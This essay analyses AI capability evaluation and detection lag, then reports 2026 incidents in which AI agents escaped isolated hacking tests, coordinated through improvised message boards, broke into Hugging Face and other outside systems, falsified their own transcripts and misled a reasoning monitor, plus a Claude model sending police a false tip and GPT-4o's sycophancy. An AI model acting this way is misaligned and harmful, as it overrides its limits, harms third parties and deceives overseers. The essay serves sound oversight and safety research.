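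Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, requires a public report on risks every three to six months, but this schedule doesn't govern testing. Each report covers the company's models up to a date no more than thirty days before publication, so a risk that arose just after one report's cut-off could go unreported for seven months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within thirty days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. This shortens the delay, but only for risks that the company has already noticed.

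The commitments attached to thresholds have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it says it can't follow all of the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Google also considers what other public models can do when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Both policies therefore partly resemble Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which permitted more danger as competitors' models improved.

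Google and Anthropic both worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose the ability to manage it, but a developer may not be able to confirm that it has reached this threshold until afterwards. One of Google's thresholds applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Anthropic's applies if a model could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. A company that waits to observe a faster pace will learn of the danger only once it is under way. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

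OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in programming and hacking by Astra, an unreleased model. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. By 18 August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI acted because it could not be sure, which is safer than waiting for proof that a model has reached Critical.

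### How the lag builds up

Detection lag is the time between when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and when someone finds out. Developers may have to wait for the next test, and evaluators then need time to run it and interpret the results. The test may also reveal only part of the ability and let a dangerous model pass.

Suppose a developer tests its newest model every six months and needs one month to get results, while the ability of its newest models doubles every four months. If a model reaches the dangerous level the day after a test, the developer finds out about seven months later. By then ability has doubled 1.75 times, so the newest model is at about 3.4 times the dangerous level (2^1.75). To get a warning in time, the developer has to set its warning threshold at about 30% of the dangerous level (1 ÷ 3.4). If danger begins with hacking tasks that would take an expert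 100 hours, the threshold has to be tasks that would take about 30 hours.

With monthly tests and results in two weeks, the longest wait is a month and a half. Ability grows by a factor of only 1.3 in that time, so the alarm can be set at 77% of the dangerous level. In general, if L is the longest wait and d is the doubling time, the alarm should be set at 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level.

How long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed depends heavily on how fast AI abilities grow. METR estimated in early 2025 that the length of the tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. The table compares that rate with faster ones.

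| Doubling time | Growth before anyone knows, six-monthly tests | Alarm level | Growth before anyone knows, monthly tests | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0-fold | 50% | 1.2-fold | 86% |
| 4 months | 3.4-fold | 30% | 1.3-fold | 77% |
| 2 months | 11.3-fold | 9% | 1.7-fold | 59% |

The drawback of a low alarm is that it often goes off well before a model becomes dangerous. With tests every six months and the alarm at 30%, a model that reaches 30% just before a test triggers a warning six months early. The developer may then spend half a year restricting a model that is still safe. With monthly tests, the warning comes at most a month early, so frequent testing reduces needless caution as well as late discovery.

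Testing more often does not reveal ability that the test fails to draw out. If a test reveals only half of what a model can do, the measured score trails the true one by one doubling, which is four months in the example. The alarm then has to be set at 15% with six-monthly tests and at 39% with monthly ones. Such a shortfall is realistic. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the time of Gemini 1.5, a Google DeepMind researcher said that a few weeks of deliberate effort had raised the model's scores on such tests by about another 30%.

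Safeguards also take time to build. If they take three months, the alarm for six-monthly tests drops from 30% to 18%, even when the tests draw out everything the model can do. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer can always gain time by delaying a release, but a delay does not remove dangers that arise inside the company.

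### Simulating the lag

Bova, Di Stefano and Han describe imperfect testing with a formula. They rank tests by how severe a danger each can reveal, on a single scale, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous the model is. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because they assume that a model always fails tests of abilities beyond its true level. If that true level is yₜ, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level y is

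F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

Here r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. This sensitivity is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. Only tests between y and yₜ count, since only they can show that the model is above y.

Suppose y is the dangerous level and the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit of danger throughout. When the model has only just reached y, the integral is zero and the tests are certain to miss the crossing. The chance of a miss falls to e^(−0.5), or about 61%, when the model is one unit beyond y, and to e^(−2), or about 14%, at four units. Sparse tests therefore cause a lag even if evaluators run them every day. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests close to the level of today's best models, which track steady progress, and tests of much more severe abilities, which limit how long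 a crossing can go unnoticed.

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) then simulated the lag using METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Bova projected the seven-month doubling in this length from 2025 to 2030 in three-month steps. In the same data, a task that takes a person twice as long typically costs about twice as much to run as a test. A full evaluation ranged from tasks that a model would complete 90% of the time to those it would complete 10% of the time.

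Bova then cut the budget and assumed that evaluators would first drop the hardest tasks, which cost the most. If a test has equal numbers of tasks lasting one, two, four and eight hours, the eight-hour tasks account for 8/15 of the cost. For each budget, the simulation repeatedly drew random tasks, simulated whether the model succeeded at each one, and recorded whether the results showed that the model had crossed a threshold of 2^20 seconds, or roughly two weeks.

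The simulation compared two ways of reading the results. A logistic estimator fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which success falls to half. A weighted score adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. Bova considers this close to what most evaluators already do. The logistic estimator detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score did so only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely to miss it for the whole period.

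Suppose a test's easy tasks are worth 10 points in total, its medium tasks 20 and its hard tasks 30, and the alarm goes off at 40. Without the hard tasks, even a perfect model scores only 30, which is too low to set off the alarm. A curve fitted to the remaining results can be used to estimate performance on the missing tasks, because a model that completes nearly all the medium tasks can probably complete some of the hard ones.

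The comparison somewhat favours the logistic estimator, because the simulated models' success rates follow the same kind of curve that the estimator fits. Real abilities may be less regular. The simulation also leaves out the time evaluators need to interpret results and the possibility of poor elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability. Its median lag excludes runs that never detected the crossing. Still, Bova's advice takes little extra work to follow, and evaluators who record each task's difficulty can get an earlier warning from the same number of tests.

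### What a passed safety test can show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish the least a model can do but not the most, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better prompts or tools.

In one example, researchers first found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of common software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. Anyone who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

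Failing to find a dangerous ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, though the strength of that evidence depends on the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. If a test would reveal it 80% of the time, not finding it reduces the chance to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%. If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, not finding it reduces the chance only to about 15%. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has a principled way to tell which kind of test they are running.

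The risk of missing a dangerous ability may be manageable for misuse, because evaluators only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers could. Evaluators may have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of these if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Evaluators can't use attackers' skill as a benchmark for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out.

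Safety buffers also depend on forecasting the next model, which is a different task from testing today's. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a buffer works only if models always acquire some lesser ability before the dangerous one, evaluators can measure that lesser ability, and the gap between the two is long enough for a test to fall within it. The gap may be too short, or the same improvement may produce both abilities at once. The second possibility is plausible for hacking, since most of the gains in Moonshot's K3.1 Pro seem to have come from general training in programming.

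In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models are scaled up.

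Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They also think nobody can yet rigorously justify the assumption about the gap. Regulators who accepted both positions would have to halt the development of high-risk models now, much as Liebert and Schmidt thought Collingridge's criteria might stop new technologies altogether. A reader can accept Barnett and Thiergart's account of what tests can't show and still dispute the halt, because they don't weigh its drawbacks.

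### Too few evaluators, and models that recognise tests

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, so they could not run large evaluations in time. Companies grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies.

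Good tests have also become expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Older tests are less useful because the best models now get nearly everything right, and a test on which every model scores 95% can't show which is close to a threshold.

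Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies justified releases by arguing that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards could contain a dangerous model, which requires different tests. OpenAI's announcement about Astra suggests that by August 2026 the argument no longer held for hacking, somewhat later than Shlegeris expected.

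Money and time can't fully solve the problem of models that recognise tests. Chan said that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them, so evaluators have to work out how a model would behave if it did not know. If a model deliberately does badly, its score can stay level while its ability grows, and there is no fixed limit on how long that ability can go unnoticed. Testing more often would only produce the same misleading score. Evaluators can sometimes overcome this by training the model further on the task, but this requires examples of success, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and nobody has those for an undiscovered method of attack.

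Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that safety tests might make the problem worse, because developers who keep discarding training methods whose models fail may gradually select methods that produce models good at appearing safe. Google now treats a model's ability to understand its own situation and get round basic oversight as a warning level in itself. Models that reach this level are periodically assessed for the risk that they will act against their developer's wishes, including when they are used inside the company. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor.

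### Why an imperfect alarm can still be worth having

Thresholds can be useful even when a developer misjudges the buffer. In the earlier example, suppose each month of unnecessary safeguards counts as 1 unit of loss, each month of dangerous ability without safeguards counts as 10, and the developer adds safeguards as soon as it gets a warning. If it tests every six months with no buffer, the warning comes one to seven months late, and four on average, for an average loss of 40 units. With the alarm at 30%, the warning comes three months early on average, for a loss of 3.

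If ability doubles every two months instead of four, the buffer lasts only three and a half months, and the warning comes too late more than half the time. The average loss rises to about 11 units, still far below 40. A developer can therefore benefit from setting its alarm early without forecasting progress accurately.

Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished model and a release date to decide that the test result is acceptable after all. It gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, though a weaker one if the company can redefine the threshold. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but "not a panacea". Even Barnett and Thiergart think tests can show the latest point at which a developer must act.

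The calculation assumes that the test detects the ability, that the developer responds, and that a developer without thresholds would have been no more careful. Shevlane and colleagues worried about misplaced trust in test results. A company that releases a dangerous model because it passed a test would have done better to admit that it did not know whether the model was safe.

Testing before release also comes too late for harm that begins inside the company. In July, after OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad aims to do damage during training or the developer's own tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training.

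## The Hugging Face break-in: harm from models still being tested

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had already raised Hobbhahn's worry about harm inside AI companies in January 2025. It argued that testing a model before public release comes too late for some risks, because the model can do damage while only its maker has access to it.

### Why a release test can come too late

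Manufacturers crash-test cars and run clinical trials of drugs before selling them, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. A car that stays in the factory doesn't endanger the public. METR argued that a powerful AI model is different, because a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing the model or using it privately. Thieves could steal its weights, or employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company, possibly while still in training.

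A release test does little to prevent any of this. A thief can take the weights whether or not the model has passed, and misuse by staff or misbehaviour by the model may happen before the test begins. METR added that secrecy makes matters worse, because it exposes people to risk from a model they have never heard of. It pointed to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers and developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

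The logic is hard to fault, but METR had little evidence in early 2025. It argued from what models might become able to do and cited no case of an unreleased model harming an outsider.

METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from its customers by withdrawing a model from public use, and the risk from its staff by stopping internal use, but a thief could still steal the trained weights. The developer could delete the weights, but it would lose what it had paid for. In Collingridge's terms, training is less corrigible than release even though it comes earlier.

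METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, but also to test them earlier, at the latest before wide internal use. It wanted them to forecast a model's abilities so that they did not build one their safeguards couldn't handle, to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, and to monitor what happened inside the company. METR also asked companies to publish their rules for scaling up and for disclosing dangerous abilities, and to protect whistleblowers better, so that the public could have some assurance that companies followed those rules.

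Even an early test requires running the model. In July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in began during a test.

### From a hacking test to a real attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but hundreds of them worked together, got online and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

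The first signs had come two months earlier, during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not learn what it meant. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed the hacking tests. The rebuild accidentally erased a message board the agents had improvised, but they had made another by 8 July.

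Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. The next day it linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, and on 21 July it told the public.

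OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine part of the record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI (2026) first stated that the models had gone after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved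 their scores.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, records of everything an agent wrote and did. These were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators said they had noted anything important that it removed. They were not asked to examine the events in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The scale of the attack therefore has independent support, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from the company itself.

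The attack supports METR's conclusion better than its list of dangers. The investigators found agents trying to cheat on a test, not to seize control of the company. Nobody stole a model, and no employee misused one. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that required testing only before release would never have applied to it.

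### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs were going ahead. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the break-in, but also because it was worried by the hacking ability of Astra, the unreleased model that had prompted its August announcement.

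OpenAI had already built software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. The software monitored many large training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

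OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitors for the investigation, so monitors built without that knowledge might have done worse.

The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified material, all of it small in scale. A developer that relies on such records to find out what went wrong needs at least one copy that the agents can't alter.

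### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, found three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

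In each case, Anthropic had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a setup mistake had left them online without either company's knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it before the library removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

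The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic came across a fourth case, in which an early Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Evidence of a real break-in was already in the company's logs when it assessed Opus 4.6 against its capability thresholds in February. After the August discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this turned up no other case as serious.

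Anthropic also took some weeks to understand what it had found. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 had treated the real internet as a test, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise when it is being tested. When researchers showed it the evidence from its own run one piece at a time, it judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly said so about only 1% of them.

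This kind of harm can happen without a mistake in the test's setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Outside testing, which some evaluators want to start during training, can therefore put third parties at risk, just as a company's own testing can.

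Other incidents did not involve hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites or submitted sensitive forms. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene.

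The tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the case is limited evidence about unreleased models, but it shows that a company's tests can harm outsiders at any stage of a model's life.

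### How long each incident went unnoticed

The table shows how long after each event the developer discovered it. The date Anthropic found the false tip comes from *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) on Novaknown, a minor news site, but it fits the other reports.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
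| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | 26 May | One team in late May; its significance only after the alert of 19 July | Days for the team, about eight weeks for the company | Investigation of the break-in |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | Up to 10 days | An alert about OpenAI's own network |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Six to eight months | Gathering records for METR |
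| Three further Claude models do the same | From April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic's test logs |

The detection lag described in the previous section builds up while a developer waits for the next test. Here the tests had already produced the evidence, but either nobody had examined it or the person who had seen it did not pass it on effectively. OpenAI's shorter delay does not prove that it was more watchful than Anthropic, because its agents attacked on a much larger scale and then set off an internal alarm. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone on outside systems.

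Rare events are also easy to miss in a sample. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. The three incidents it found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. If a reviewer reads a random 1% of the runs and always recognises a break-in, the chance of finding at least one of the six is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Reading 10% raises the chance to 47%. To find such events quickly, a company has to check nearly every run, and only software can do that at this scale.

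### Safeguards for the tests themselves

Developers remove safeguards from a model for hacking tests because they want to know the most it can do. If the model refused to attack anything, it would score low, and they would learn little about what a criminal could do with stolen or modified weights. But removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous than ordinary use. After the break-in, OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. At a ratio of 100, 10,000 unprotected runs would produce about as many attempts as a million protected ones.

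An early test therefore exposes outsiders to the danger it is supposed to measure. METR had called for monitoring and security along with earlier tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had put considerable effort into monitoring their staff's coding agents, which are part of internal deployment, but had monitored tests less closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

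Most of the remedies leave the model's abilities alone and control its surroundings. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers of its unreleased models to adopt the following practices, and says that it follows them too:

- Isolate the test from the internet by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
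- State which systems the model may touch, and phrase limits as orders, not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Monitor every run as it happens, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Checking that each task had a solution would have removed much of the pressure on OpenAI's agents, because they mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. But evaluators can't always check this, since they may not know whether the hardest tasks have a solution.

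Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that could block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but one that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning firmly described everything as simulated, which misled the monitor too. A model penalised by a monitor during training may learn to evade it, so Anthropic had to build a modified version for training.

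Isolation makes tests less realistic. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against the risk. For now, the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in hacking tests. Both will learn less about how models behave online, at least until they can supervise online tests better.

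### Easy to stop, slow to notice

Only a lack of knowledge kept the developers from acting sooner, and they could act quickly once they knew what was happening. OpenAI began stopping test runs on the day of the alert, and Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it first saw suspicious transcripts. No customers depended on the OpenAI prototype and nobody outside the company had a copy, so OpenAI could shut it down without asking anyone.

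Anthropic had shown that correcting a model can take little time when a problem is found early. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. They went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the exercises that had taught the behaviour. In April, the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty.

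A team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and going online in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Collingridge thought that early knowledge was missing because nobody could have it, but here one team had it, and the company still treated the July outage as a security problem without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and who could stop a run, not better forecasting, and it has since promised clearer rules.

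The companies also had easy control only over their models. OpenAI could switch off its agents but could not undo what they had done on Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic could not undo the installation of a malicious package on other people's machines. There was also little time to act. The second message board appeared on 8 July, and agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so a weekly review of transcripts could easily have come too late.

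### Whether the damage was too small to matter

A sceptic could say that these incidents are reassuring because the mistakes were corrigible in Collingridge's sense. Nobody died, OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Anthropic says that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". The companies published embarrassing details, delayed research to make repairs, and learned from each other. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents when it did, and Anthropic found the fourth while preparing for METR's investigation.

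Newer models show some evidence of improvement. In a simulated version of the software library incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

The damage was small partly because of luck. The internal research model stopped its attack, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies checking new software for danger, but ordinary businesses might have installed it instead.

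The learning was also less orderly than the objection suggests. OpenAI repaired its systems after the July outage and went back to testing, and agents had internet access again by 8 July. Outsiders stopped some of the harm before the developers knew about it. Hugging Face contained the attack on its servers, and the software library removed Claude's package automatically. But the police and the two companies that Anthropic reached learned what had happened only because Anthropic told them. That kind of learning depends on whether a company is willing to search its own records and publish what it finds.

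Both companies have slowed some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports paused training and delayed releases, but says of the companies that "neither is stopping". If models' capabilities grow faster than the companies' ability to monitor them, the next incident could do more damage even if developers notice it sooner.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. If each entry gave the dates when the incident happened and when it was discovered, outsiders could see whether the delay in discovery was shrinking. Readers can't judge this from the table, because all its incidents took place before the companies introduced their new safeguards.

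## GPT-4o: a fault found after release, and a model users would not give up

OpenAI could see that its agents had done harm once it understood their records, but harm is harder to recognise when the record shows a friendly conversation and a satisfied customer. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused the model to flatter people, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI needed two attempts, six months apart, to withdraw the model itself.

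### The tests that the update passed

OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and several other changes each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

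Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch.

| Check before launch | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
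| A/B test | Whether a small group of users preferred it to other versions | They did, and came back more often |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some found it slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | – | Not part of the launch process |

The details about the candidate versions and returning users come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version did too much to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI agrees that it chose to follow the good numbers over its testers' unease.

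Before the release, OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. So the suspicion existed, but nobody had turned it into a measurement that could carry as much weight as an A/B test.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval, which training had already given too much weight. Withholding questions from the developers, as Google DeepMind does in its assurance evaluations, would not have helped, because OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether people liked the answers.

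### Three days to a rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. One user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, the company had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

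This decision was highly corrigible by Collingridge's standards. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company could change the model for all of them without replacing any equipment. Monitoring took little effort because users posted the evidence themselves.

The rollback removed only part of the fault. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Although the glaring fault lasted only a few days, a milder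 one was in the default model for more than four months.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It is unclear how many of them would have fallen ill anyway, but the cases show that OpenAI took longer to correct its mistake than the three-day repair suggests.

### Two attempts to retire the model

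On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Willison (2025) pointed out that it gave no notice. The new model was less likely to validate whatever a user said, and many users found it cold. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August every paying user had it again and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

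*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English posts on X that used #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public differ from those who quietly switch models. The study therefore shows what the protesters valued, but not how common their feelings were.

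OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in early 2026. On 29 January, it gave subscribers fifteen days' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more warmth and a choice of styles, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share was higher among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. With a user base of 800 million, 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

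OpenAI also had a reason for the retirement that it did not give in that announcement. Its officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, breakdowns and a killing that involved ChatGPT users. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, some of them aimed at Altman, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

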